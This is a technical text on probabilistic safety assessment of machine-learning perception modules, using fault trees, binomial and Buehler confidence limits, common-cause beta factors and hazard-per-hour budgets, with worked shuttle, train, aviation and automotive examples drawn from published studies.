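Testing the whole system becomes impractical when the permitted hazard rate is very low. Showing that a system fails at most once in a million runs, for example, takes about three million runs without a failure. For rare hazards, safety engineers therefore usually calculate the system's failure probability from those of its parts, and their standard tool is the fault tree. According to *PFL* (2023), which introduces a probabilistic logic for fault trees, the US aviation and nuclear regulators require fault trees, as does the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262.

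### Gates and cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram with the hazard, called the top event, at its root. Below it, engineers write the failures that could cause it, then the causes of those failures, until they reach basic events, which they don't break down further. Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if any of the events directly below the gate occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

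In a simple tree for the shuttle, the top event is that the shuttle cannot stop in time for a pedestrian. This happens if the brakes fail or if two detection channels, one with a camera and one with a laser scanner, both miss the pedestrian. Each channel misses the pedestrian if its network does or if the power supply that the channels share fails. The probabilities are invented:

| Basic event | Probability per crossing |
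|---|---|
| B: the brakes fail | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| S: the shared power supply fails | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| C: the camera network misses the pedestrian | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| L: the laser-scanner network misses the pedestrian | 1 × 10⁻³ |

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event from it leaves a group that no longer causes the top event. The minimal cut sets here are {B}, {S} and {C, L}. The group {C, S} is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because S alone causes the top event.

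The top event occurs exactly when every event in at least one minimal cut set occurs. The union bound therefore gives

P(top event) ≤ Σ P(all events in the cut set),

with one term for each minimal cut set. If the basic events are independent, each term is a product of their probabilities. For the shuttle, the sum is 10⁻⁶ + 2 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 4 × 10⁻⁶. With events this rare, the bound is almost exact.

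Another way is to work up the tree gate by gate. For two independent inputs, *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) gives the probability of an AND gate as p₁p₂ and of an OR gate as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This method gives the wrong answer when a basic event appears in more than one branch. Each of the shuttle's channels fails with a probability of 0.001002, and multiplying the two probabilities treats the shared power supply as two independent ones. The total then comes to 2 × 10⁻⁶, half the correct value.

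### Basic events for a learned module

A basic event must be defined precisely enough to determine whether the failure occurred on each demand or in each hour of operation. For the shuttle's camera, a demand could be a crossing with a pedestrian in the shuttle's path. The basic event is then the camera channel's failure to report the pedestrian in time for the shuttle to stop.

Aviation engineers have traditionally assigned failure probabilities only to hardware. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the guidelines for software prescribe a rigorous development process and avoid failure probabilities. A trained network is also deterministic, since the same image always produces the same output. Pai justifies using a probability because the images arrive at random, and defines it as the long-run share of inputs for which the output is wrong.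 The probability therefore depends on the network's environment and can change if the shuttle moves to a new route, even with the same software.

Miscoverage seldom meets this definition because it concerns a single prediction and includes harmless misses, while the basic event concerns a whole crossing. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a failure analysis for automated driving, uses events closer to the hazard. In one of its trees, hazardous braking results from missed objects, underestimates of the car's own speed, or both, and an error counts only if it exceeds a threshold.

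The closest conformal quantity is the miss probability of a joint score for the whole crossing. A step with no safe action, the other term in the soundness lemma's bound, can be a separate basic event. Such a tree still counts every miss as a failure because, as *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) points out, cause and effect in a fault tree are deterministic. If the planner recovers from half of all misses, the engineers have to combine the miss event with "the planner does not recover" in an AND gate and measure how often the planner fails to recover after a miss.

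### Confidence limits in place of exact probabilities

Conventional analysis enters one exact number for each basic event, but *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) points out that nobody knows these numbers exactly in practice. What the engineers have is a test record. If k of n independent demands ended in failure, the exact binomial upper limit u is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only δ. It equals the 1 − δ quantile of the distribution Beta(k+1, n−k). *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), on conformal prediction for clinical decisions, uses the corresponding lower limit. With no failures, the upper limit is

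u = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n,

so 3,000 trials without a failure give about 0.001 at 95% confidence.

Engineers can insert such limits into any tree that has only AND and OR gates. With independent basic events, the top-event probability is

P(top) = pᵢ · P(top | event i occurs) + (1 − pᵢ) · P(top | event i does not occur).

In a fault tree without negations, an additional failure can't prevent the top event, so the top event is at least as likely when component i fails as when it works. P(top) therefore never falls when pᵢ rises, and replacing every pᵢ with its upper limit gives an upper limit for P(top). If each limit i is wrong with probability at most δᵢ, then by the union bound this result holds with confidence at least 1 − Σδᵢ, even if several limits come from the same test runs.

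Dividing the error probability among many events raises the limit for each event surprisingly little. With 20 basic events and 95% confidence overall, equal shares are 0.25% each, which only doubles each limit, from 3.0/n to 6.0/n, for tests without failures. The engineers can make the increase smaller for the other events by giving a very small share to an event with plentiful data, such as brake failure, as long as they fix the shares before seeing the results.

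Some components can both prevent and cause hazards. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) analyses a braking system with an additional detector that recognises unfamiliar images and can override the main component. An override prevents some cases of missed braking, but it makes the car brake needlessly when the road is clear. Engineers who measure how often the detector overrides therefore need a lower limit on that rate for the missed-braking fault tree and an upper limit for the needless-braking fault tree.

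A conformal α cannot replace u because the coverage guarantee is only marginal and has no δ. Suppose engineers calibrate a module on 999 crossings and use the largest score as the threshold, so α = 0.001. The installed module's miss rate follows a Beta distribution and has a 37% probability of exceeding 0.001. If a tree contains ten such modules, each calibrated on its own data, the probability that at least one exceeds its α is 99%. For the same threshold, the tree should use the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate, which is 0.003.

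### The beta-factor model

Suppose each of the shuttle's two channels went through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, each fails in at most about 0.001 of demands. If their failures are independent, the AND gate gives a probability of at most about 10⁻⁶ that both fail on the same demand. This bound requires both channel limits to hold, so its confidence is 90%. For 95% confidence overall, each limit needs 97.5% confidence (δ = 2.5%), which raises the bound to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

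Reliability engineers often represent dependence with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both channels, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = βp + (1 − β)²p².

| Assumption about the two channels | Limit on P(both fail) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% |
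| β = 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 90% |
| β = 20% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 90% |
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 95% |

With β = 5%, shared causes account for 98% of the joint failures, and the limit is about 50 times the independent one. In the last row, the engineers use only the fact that the pair can't fail more often than either channel alone, so a single limit is enough. Shared causes also reduce the benefit of better channels. If both channels' failure probabilities fall by a factor of ten, the independent product falls by a factor of 100, but the result for β = 5% falls only by about ten.

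The trials contain no information about β because nothing failed in them. To show with 95% confidence that β is at most 5%, the engineers would need 59 failures of one channel, none of which the other channel shared. At one failure in 1,000 demands, this takes about 59,000 demands with both channels running. Without such data, the engineers have to estimate β by judgement, and 5% may well be optimistic for learned modules. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, program 20 shared every failure of program 8.

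### One dataset behind two events

The engineers' uncertainty can also create dependence. Suppose both channels use the same network with identical cameras, and the engineers have one set of tests for it. Both channels then have the same unknown failure probability p. Even if the channels fail independently for any given p, the probability that both fail is the average of p², written E[p²], which exceeds the square of the average of p by the variance of p. Varying difficulty raised the rate of joint failures between separately written programs in the same way.

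If the engineers start with a uniform prior and see 999 trials without a failure, their uncertainty about p follows a Beta(1, 1000) distribution. The mean is 1/1001, and E[p²] is 2/(1001 × 1002), almost exactly twice the square of the mean. For three identical channels, E[p³] is about six times the cube of the mean. Apostolakis and Kaplan described the problem in 1981, and risk analysts call it the state-of-knowledge correlation. The factor shrinks as the engineers observe more failures, because they then know p more precisely. For two channels, it is 1.1 after nine failures. More data does not shrink the effect of a shared cause such as fog.

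The same factor affects conformal prediction. If the engineers calibrate one threshold on 1,000 crossings, set it at the largest score and install it in both channels, the miss rate has a Beta(1, 1000) distribution over possible calibrations. Entering α² at the AND gate then understates the average risk by a factor of two, even if the channels err independently. OR gates don't have this problem, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

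Confidence limits also avoid this problem. If p is at most u with 95% confidence, then p² is at most u² with the same confidence. Shared data help here because one limit applies to both events, so the confidence stays at 95% instead of falling to 90% with two separate limits.

Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, distinguish dependence between the failures themselves from dependence between their uncertain probabilities. They note that analysts generally assume the uncertain probabilities are independent, and show that this assumption can change the result as much as the assumption about the failures.

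### From uncertain inputs to the top event

Monte Carlo propagation is the simplest way to carry uncertainty through a large tree. The computer draws a value for every basic event's probability from its distribution, calculates the top-event probability, and repeats this thousands of times. It must use the same draw for events that share a dataset, or the state-of-knowledge correlation is lost. The resulting distribution depends on the priors. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* points out that the priors on the basic events fix the prior on the top event. Many vague priors in a tree can therefore produce a strong prior on the hazard that doesn't reflect any engineer's belief.

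Interval methods need no distributions. They compute the lowest and highest top-event probability that is consistent with a range for each input. A probability box lies between the two approaches. It is a pair of curves that enclose an unknown distribution, and engineers can build one from a small number of tests. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues applied both to a fault tree for a pressure tank with six components. The middle column comes from intervals for all components, and the last one from probability boxes for the three relays and intervals for the rest:

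| Dependence between failures | Failure probability of the system (× 10⁻⁵) | Probability that it is at most 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.95 to 4.05 | 97% to 100% |
| Partly known | 2.95 to 6.55 | 88% to 100% |
| Unknown | 2.50 to 19.05 | 0% to 100% |

The jump in the last row comes from the cut sets. The tank and one relay can each cause the top event alone, and their upper limits add up to 4.05 × 10⁻⁵. The pressure switch matters only in combination with another failure, so its contribution is negligible under independence. If the engineers know nothing about dependence, the switch might always fail together with another component, so the sum must include its full upper limit of 15 × 10⁻⁵.

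Fuzzy fault trees also replace exact inputs with ranges, and they assign a degree of possibility to each value in a range. These degrees can record an expert's opinion, but they are not confidence levels, so they offer no guarantee about how often the final range is wrong.

Separate limits for each component waste some evidence because they allow for the worst case in every test at once. A Buehler limit, from a 1957 paper by Robert Buehler, treats all the component tests as one observation. Engineers first rank the possible test results from best to worst. For each combination of component failure probabilities, they calculate the chance of a result at least as good as the one they observed. The limit is the highest system failure probability among the combinations for which this chance exceeds δ.

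Suppose two independent channels, with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, each complete 3,000 trials without a failure, and the engineers rank results by the total number of failures. The chance of a clean record is about exp(−3000(p₁ + p₂)). This exceeds 5% only if p₁ + p₂ is below 0.001, so the product p₁p₂ is at most 0.0005², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is a sixth of the bound obtained from separate limits on p₁ and p₂.

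The limit depends heavily on how the possible test results are ranked. Ranking them by the estimated failure probability of the pair raises the limit to 0.001, because this estimate is zero whenever either channel has no failures. A result in which the other channel failed every trial then counts as equal to one in which neither channel failed. The engineers must therefore choose the ranking before the tests.

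The gain also applies to OR gates. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Zhaohui Li, 2026) gives an example of a system that works only if both of its components work. One component passed all six of its tests and the other passed all eight. At 90% confidence, combining separate limits for the components gives a system reliability of at least 0.417. The Buehler limit is 0.681, the same as for six tests of the complete system without a failure.

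Computing the limit for larger problems requires a numerical search, and a search that stops early sets the limit on system reliability too high. In Zhaohui Li's example, a search could stop at a reliability of 0.85 for each component and report 0.7225 for the system. If the true reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the system's is 0.72, and the clean record that leads to this false claim occurs 11.3% of the time, more than the permitted 10%. Li avoids this by dividing the possible probabilities into regions and discarding a region only after proving that it can't contain the answer, so the reported limit is valid whenever the computation stops. The tests covered only systems with one or two components, so they don't show how well the method works for trees with dozens of basic events.

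For the shuttle's two channels, with 3,000 clean trials each, the methods give these results:

| Method | Result for the AND gate at 95% |
|---|---|
| Buehler limit, ranked by total failures | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Monte Carlo, uniform priors, separate draws | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Monte Carlo, uniform prior, one draw for both channels | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Separate binomial limits, multiplied | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Interval method, unknown dependence | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

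The Monte Carlo figures are percentiles of belief given the priors, while the others have guaranteed coverage. All the figures except the last assume that the channels fail independently, and these differ by at most a factor of six. A β of 5% would add at least 2 × 10⁻⁵ to each of them. Estimating shared causes is therefore more worthwhile than improving the propagation method.

### Published trees with learned components

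Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a "No Entry" sign. The top event is a malfunction of the warning. This malfunction has minor severity and may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai's tree corrects an earlier one that treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. A learned detector can miss a sign while the equipment is working normally, so the new tree includes such misses as a separate event.

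The learned component's probability of missing a sign must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The component processes 12 images and reports a sign if it detects one in at least six, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If misses are independent and each image has a miss probability q, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the requirement holds for q up to about 0.124. Pai sets the limit on q at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

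Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them with realistic sequences. But a per-image requirement set this way could be far too weak. Suppose the network misses 5% of images in most conditions, but 60% in low sun, which affects 1% of taxi operations. It misses 5.6% of images overall, well within the limit. In low sun, though, it misses seven or more of the 12 images 67% of the time, so it fails in 0.67% of all taxi operations, 33 times the permitted share.

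The safety argument has to be based on the requirement per taxi operation, which needs different data from the error rate per image. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples are enough to estimate the error rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability per operation is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, the engineers would need about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign and no failures.

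*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) uses a hazard analysis and a fault tree to set a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per landing approach for a runway detector. A search through simulated approaches estimated the failure rate at 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the limit. The search was stopped early to show what a developer could do after a bad result. One option is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs well. The guidance system must then work without the detector farther out, which changes the rest of the fault tree.

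The simulated estimate has no confidence limit, and the real test data are too few to establish one near 10⁻⁴. They consist of 3,488 images from nine flights. If each flight counts as one independent case, nine flights without a failure would show only that the failure probability is below 28% at 95% confidence.

Fault trees can also guide design before anyone knows the component probabilities. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance (2021)* builds fault trees for an underwater vehicle with a learned object detector, starting from a systematic study of how its data flows can go wrong. It then varies the basic-event probabilities until the risk of the top event, such as failing to keep a safe distance from an underwater structure, is tolerable. The resulting probabilities are targets that the components still have to meet.

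The boldest figure comes from Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They designed obstacle detection for driverless freight trains from three modules with two camera channels each. One channel in each module uses a neural network, and the other can use conventional image processing. The train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. Their calculation has three steps:

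1. Each channel misses an obstacle with an assumed probability of 0.04. If the channels are independent, a module misses it with probability 0.04², or 0.0016.
2. Obstacles or badly degraded images occur twice in 24 hours. A single module would therefore fail 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. (The published figure, 6 × 10⁻⁵, doesn't match these inputs.)
3. If the modules are independent too, all three miss together 0.0016³ × 2/24 times an hour, or 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

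The design's apparent margin, a factor of almost 300 below the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷, depends almost entirely on the modules failing independently. If all three modules shared 1% of their failures, the rate would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 13 times the tolerable rate. The design meets the tolerable rate only if the modules share fewer than about one failure in 1,300.

The evidence for independence is much weaker than that. Gleirscher and colleagues propose to identify the pixels that determined each channel's answer and test the two sets for statistical dependence. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still both overlook a grey object on grey ballast. Finding no dependence also doesn't show that the shared fraction is below 0.1%. The only remaining common cause they name is bad weather, and they expect at least one channel to recognise it and stop the train. They acknowledge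 that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only for random hardware faults.

One way to include weather is to evaluate the tree separately for each set of conditions and then average the results, weighted by how often each set occurs. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, provide a way to estimate the inputs. They divide the operating conditions into situations such as "rain, strong wind, night", estimate a component's failure probability in each one, and update the estimates with field data. This reveals which situations have too little data for a confident estimate, which a single overall failure rate would hide. So far, they have tested the method on single components, including a pedestrian detector, and leave combining several components to future work. A tree with eight situations and six channels would need 48 separate limits on failure probability, each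 supported by enough tests of its own.

If the engineers leave a failure out of the tree, the calculation treats its probability as zero, whichever propagation method they use. In the shuttle's tree, a single overlooked cause that occurs once in 100,000 crossings would make the true top-event probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ rather than the calculated 4 × 10⁻⁶. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that classical safety cases rely on known failure modes, while developers discover many behaviours of modern AI systems only after training.

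## From failures per prediction to hazards per hour

The fault tree gave the shuttle a failure probability per crossing, whereas manufacturers and authorities usually set safety targets per hour of driving. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) derives such a target from human drivers, who have a severe accident about once in 100,000 hours. An automated vehicle that is 10 to 100 times better would have one collision in 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour on the shuttle's hazards is even stricter, because not every hazard ends in a collision.

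### The rate formula

To convert one kind of statement into the other, engineers divide the shuttle's operation into situations, such as "pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". For each situation s they need three numbers: the encounters per hour e_s, the probability m_s that the module fails in such an encounter, and the probability h_s that this failure leads to a hazard. Then

hazard rate = Σ e_s · m_s · h_s + (rate of hazards without a module failure).

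If the calibration crossings contain the same mix of situations as the service, a coverage guarantee limits the average of the middle factor, m_s, over all encounters to α. It doesn't limit m_s in any one situation, and it gives no information about e_s or h_s.

The invented figures below show how much this matters. The shuttle makes four crossings an hour, and its sets miss in exactly 5% of them on average:

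| Situation | Encounters per hour | Miss probability | Hazard given a miss | Hazards per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in clear view | 3.60 | 4% | 0.001% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pedestrian partly hidden | 0.36 | 12% | 0.1% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Child runs out at dusk | 0.04 | 32% | 5% | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| **All** | **4.00** | **5%** | | **6.8 × 10⁻⁴** |

The rarest situation accounts for 1% of the crossings but 93% of the hazards. Multiplying the averages (four crossings, a 5% miss rate and an average h_s of 0.06%) gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is almost six times too low. If the misses fell mainly in the easy crossings, the same multiplication would overestimate the rate. Cutting the detector's miss rate in clear view from 4% to 1% would lower the average miss rate from 5% to 2.3% but reduce the hazard rate by only 0.2%.

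Oboril and colleagues use a version of this formula that multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a dangerous traffic situation. They assume the two are independent, which is not true in the table. Their model allows separate terms for each type of road and speed range, which helps, but it still assumes independence within each term. For lane-following on German motorways, they conclude that the perception error rate must stay below 10⁻⁵ to meet a target of one collision in 10⁶ hours.

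### Harmless misses and hazards without a miss

Most misses do no harm. A missed pedestrian may be 60 metres away or walking away from the road, or the next frame may correct the error before it changes what the planner does. Oboril and colleagues therefore count an error only if it changes the planner's safety decision. When one vehicle follows another, this happens if the real distance is shorter than the required safe distance but the perceived distance is longer. Even then, a collision follows only in some traffic situations; for example, missing the car in front has no consequences if that car is pulling away.

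Hazards can also occur when every set contains the true value. A driver may cut in so closely that no manoeuvre avoids a collision, or the planner may react badly to a situation that the sensors detected correctly. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) modelled both kinds of accident in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*. Their "road hazard" is a state of the traffic, so it corresponds to an encounter in the formula above. When one arises, the vehicle either recognises it at once or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard can lead to an accident, resolve itself, or be recognised late, when an accident may no longer be avoidable.

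The encounter rate comes from drone recordings of more than 100 hours of motorway traffic, restricted to speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. A moment counts as a road hazard if two vehicles could collide within five seconds, should the front one brake and the rear one accelerate. The average gap between road hazards was 18 seconds, and each lasted about four seconds, which makes roughly 160 an hour. Popov and colleagues then calculated the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours of driving:

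| Road hazards overlooked | Recognised road hazards that end in an accident | Probability of an accident in 9,100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | Almost 2% |
| 5 in 10,000 | None | 8% |
| Up to 5 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | Over 80% |

The jump in the last row comes from the number of encounters. The vehicle meets about 1.5 million road hazards in 9,100 hours, so one accident per million recognised hazards adds up to about 1.5 accidents. With the lowest values that Popov and colleagues considered, about one in 9,000 overlooked road hazards ends in an accident. A detector that overlooks one hazard in 10,000 then causes about 90 times fewer accidents than the vehicle's flawed responses to recognised hazards, so better coverage would hardly change the total.

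Popov and colleagues chose the accident probabilities themselves because no dataset contains them. An accident probability of almost 2% in 9,100 hours corresponds to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is lower than the human rate of 10⁻⁵ that they cite. If one overlooked road hazard in 100 ended in an accident, the same detector would cause an accident about every 6,000 hours. The result therefore depends most on h_s, the factor with the least evidence behind it.

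### Measuring the factors in each situation

Recorded traffic can supply the encounter rates if the situations are common enough. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extends the model by dividing driving into eight states, according to whether the vehicle is at an intersection or between intersections, faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and braking or not braking. It estimates the rates of moving between states from recordings of human drivers. For fast driving between intersections, the change from not braking to braking occurred 2,870 times. The same change at an intersection occurred only twice, so its estimated rate of 1,800 per hour has a 95% confidence interval of about 200 to 5,000.

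Estimating encounter rates from recordings of human drivers also assumes that the automated vehicle will drive as people do. A shuttle that brakes more often or keeps longer gaps will meet different situations, and a new planner can change the encounter rates even if the traffic stays the same.

For the middle factor, Herd and colleagues applied CUBICS to a camera-based detector and a public set of driving images. Across all conditions, the detector found 65.3% of the people in the images. It found 65.0% in clear daylight, 58% in rain at night, and five out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog result is compatible with any true rate from 8% to 45%. Those 22 people make up less than 0.1% of the data, so they barely affect the pooled figure. On a route where 10% of encounters occur in such fog, the overall miss rate would be about 39% instead of 35%, and the effect on the hazard rate could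 be far greater.

In this test, CUBICS took the situation weights from the same images as the detection rates, so the weighted average had to equal the pooled one. The benefit was a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty, which was 21 times larger by the method's own measure. Herd and colleagues also tested what happens when the software misidentifies the situation. Moving results from clear days into the fog category soon made the detector look better in fog than it was, because there were so few real fog observations to dilute them.

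Their detection rate counts people in images, while m_s concerns the failure of a whole encounter, so the two are still different quantities. Herd and colleagues concede that missing a nearby pedestrian in full view matters more than missing a distant one behind an obstacle, and that misses may cluster, for example among people in dark clothing at night.

Patel and Jung tested whether a laser-scanner detector's error limit carries over from one condition to another. They point out that a detector that meets the limit in every weather condition also meets it for any mix of weather, so engineers don't need to know how often it rains, provided that the recorded scenes represent each kind of weather well.

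A common shortcut is to check whether the detector's uncertainty still separates correct detections from wrong ones. This is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. In Patel and Jung's data, the area was 0.84 in clear weather and 0.86 in rain, although wrong detections rose from 33% to 42% of all detections. It therefore did not reflect the extra errors that pass a clear-weather threshold in rain.

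Patel and Jung's limit applies to wrong detections, which can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, so the rate formula would need a different h_s than it uses for missed pedestrians. They leave the vehicle manufacturer to determine how often each condition occurs and to derive the limit from the risk allowed for the whole vehicle. They describe their result as evidence about one element of the system, because tracking, sensor fusion and planning lie between the detector and any hazard.

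### Ten misses in a row

For the same miscoverage, the distance a shuttle travels without a correct prediction set depends on how the misses are spaced. Suppose a module misses at ten of the 60 steps in a crossing, with steps half a second apart and the shuttle travelling at 5 metres per second. If the misses are scattered, a correct set follows each one after 2.5 metres. If all ten come in a row, the shuttle travels 25 metres without a correct set.

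A simple model shows how far apart the risks can be. Let the module miss at 5% of all steps, and let r be the probability that it misses again immediately after a miss:

| Probability r of another miss | Average length of a run of misses | Chance that the next ten steps are all misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent misses) | 1.05 steps | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 50% | 2 steps | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 10 steps | 1.9% |

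Calibration on single steps gives the same result for all three modules. To estimate m_s, the engineers need the run lengths, which they can get only from continuous recordings.

Whether a false detection is hazardous also depends on how long it persists. According to Oboril and colleagues, a false alarm on the motorway has to last more than a second to have noticeable consequences. At exactly one second, it can cause a severe rear-end collision only if the vehicle behind is following within 20 metres at 130 km/h.

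In the 2022 model by Popov and colleagues, changing the average time a road hazard stayed overlooked made no visible difference. They varied it from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds and also tried delays ten times as long. But the model assigns the same accident probability to every overlooked road hazard, however long it stays overlooked, so the result follows from that assumption and is not evidence that persistence is unimportant.

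### From a collision down to single frames

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, start from the opposite end. They take a hazard of the whole vehicle and work down to a requirement on single frames. Their worked case is a car that drives at up to 40 km/h and has to stop behind a stationary one, which it detects with a laser scanner ten times a second. The argument has four steps:

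1. Identify how a detector could cause the collision. If it loses sight of the stationary car, the vehicle stops braking.
2. Find the shortest dangerous interruption. Calculation and simulation gave 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A tracker, which remembers objects between frames, gives up on an object only after nine consecutive missed frames, so a collision takes at least 14 missed frames.
3. Bound the probability of 14 or more misses during an approach, which lasts at most 55 frames. Salay and colleagues count 14 misses anywhere in the approach as a collision, which is cautious, because scattered misses would not make the tracker lose the car.
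4. Multiply by the number of approaches, assuming one stationary car every 500 metres.

They estimated the miss rates separately for ordinary scenes and for crowded ones, with more than ten objects within 40 metres:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
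| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Share of all scenes, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two probabilities by the shares gives a collision probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues report a final result of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is a probability per frame, not per hour. The detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound is 0.008 collisions per hour, or one every 126 hours.

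Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the bound because their sample is small, even though the detector missed fewer cars there than in ordinary scenes. With the measured miss rate of 4.5% instead of the upper limit, the probability of 14 misses would be about 10⁻⁷. More test data from crowded scenes could reduce the whole bound by up to a factor of nine without changing the detector. Engineers can also use the calculation to decide where to collect data next, which is one of the method's purposes.

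The probabilities in the table assume that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this assumption appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector may miss in every frame. Suppose one stationary car in 1,000 is of this kind, such as a low trailer with an odd load. These cars raise the miss rate per frame by only 0.1 percentage points, but they contribute 10⁻³ collisions per approach, ten times the bound.

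Engineers can avoid the assumption by calibrating on whole approaches. They record the detector's error in every frame and use the 14th largest error of each approach as its nonconformity score. If an approach's score is at or below the calibrated threshold, at most 13 of its frames have errors above the threshold, too few for a collision. The guarantee holds for any pattern of misses. This again requires a lot of data, since a bound of 10⁻⁴ per approach needs at least 9,999 recorded approaches.

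The argument must also include an allowance for collisions that nobody has listed. Salay and colleagues suggest using an official American list of situations that precede crashes. The list covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and light trucks, so the remaining 0.6% could serve as the allowance. They note that this assumes automated vehicles crash in the same situations as human drivers. A learned detector can fail in situations that no human driver finds difficult, so the allowance may be much too small.

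### The shuttle at 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour

The shuttle's engineers can now finish the calculation that began with nine misses per crossing. Suppose they calibrate one joint score for all 180 sets, so that at most 5% of crossings contain a miss. Without evidence about h_s, they have to assume that every crossing with a miss ends in a hazard. At four crossings an hour, the bound is

4 × 0.05 = 0.2 hazards per hour,

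or one every five hours. It doesn't include steps with no safe action, brake failures or anything that happens between crossings.

A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per crossing. Even if the engineers could spend the whole target on misses, they would need this many recorded crossings:

| Method | Calibration crossings |
|---|---|
| One joint score, guarantee averaged over calibrations | 40 million |
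| One joint score, 95% confidence in the installed shuttle | 120 million |
| Separate calibration of 180 sets, combined by the union bound | 7.2 billion |

One shuttle would take ten million hours, or about 1,100 years, to complete 40 million crossings. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles running day and night would take 14 months, during which the engineers could not change the software in any way that affects the crossings. They would also need the true position of every pedestrian. The threshold would be the largest error in all those crossings, and the resulting regions would probably be so large that the shuttle could never move.

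### Arguments that could close the gap

The 5% guarantee and the target differ by a factor of two million. Three further arguments could supply it: dangerous encounters are rare, another safety device works when the prediction sets fail, and the shuttle has enough distance to recover. The following budget reaches the target exactly:

| Factor | Value | What the engineers must show |
|---|---|---|
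| Crossings per hour | 4 | A count from the timetable and route |
| A pedestrian enters the shuttle's path | 1% | A count on this route, in all seasons and at all hours |
| The sets miss in such a crossing | 5% | Calibration on these crossings alone |
| A separate emergency brake fails too | 0.1% | Its failure rate in crossings where the sets miss |
| The shuttle has too little distance left to recover | 5% | How long it can go without a correct set, and how often a run of misses lasts longer |

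Low exposure reduces the hazard rate less than it seems to if the engineers calibrate on all crossings together. An average miss rate of 5% allows a miss in every crossing with a pedestrian in the shuttle's path, which would raise the product of the first three factors from 0.002 to 0.04 per hour.

The engineers must measure the emergency brake's failure rate under the conditions in which the main system fails, because a shared cause such as fog can determine how often both fail. The same problem arises at an AND gate in a fault tree.

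Physical margins are the easiest to verify, because they depend on speed and distance. Suppose a person stands in the road 30 metres ahead and the shuttle brakes at 3 metres per second squared. At 36 km/h it needs 16.7 metres to stop, so it can go 1.3 seconds without a correct set. At 18 km/h it needs 4.2 metres and can go 5.2 seconds. With two predictions a second, it can tolerate two misses in a row at the higher speed and ten at the lower. If a miss follows a miss half the time, as in the middle row of the persistence table, halving the speed reduces the chance of an overlong run of misses from 1.25% to 0.005%. The calculation still requires a measured r, and a person who runs towards the shuttle leaves less time than one who stands still.

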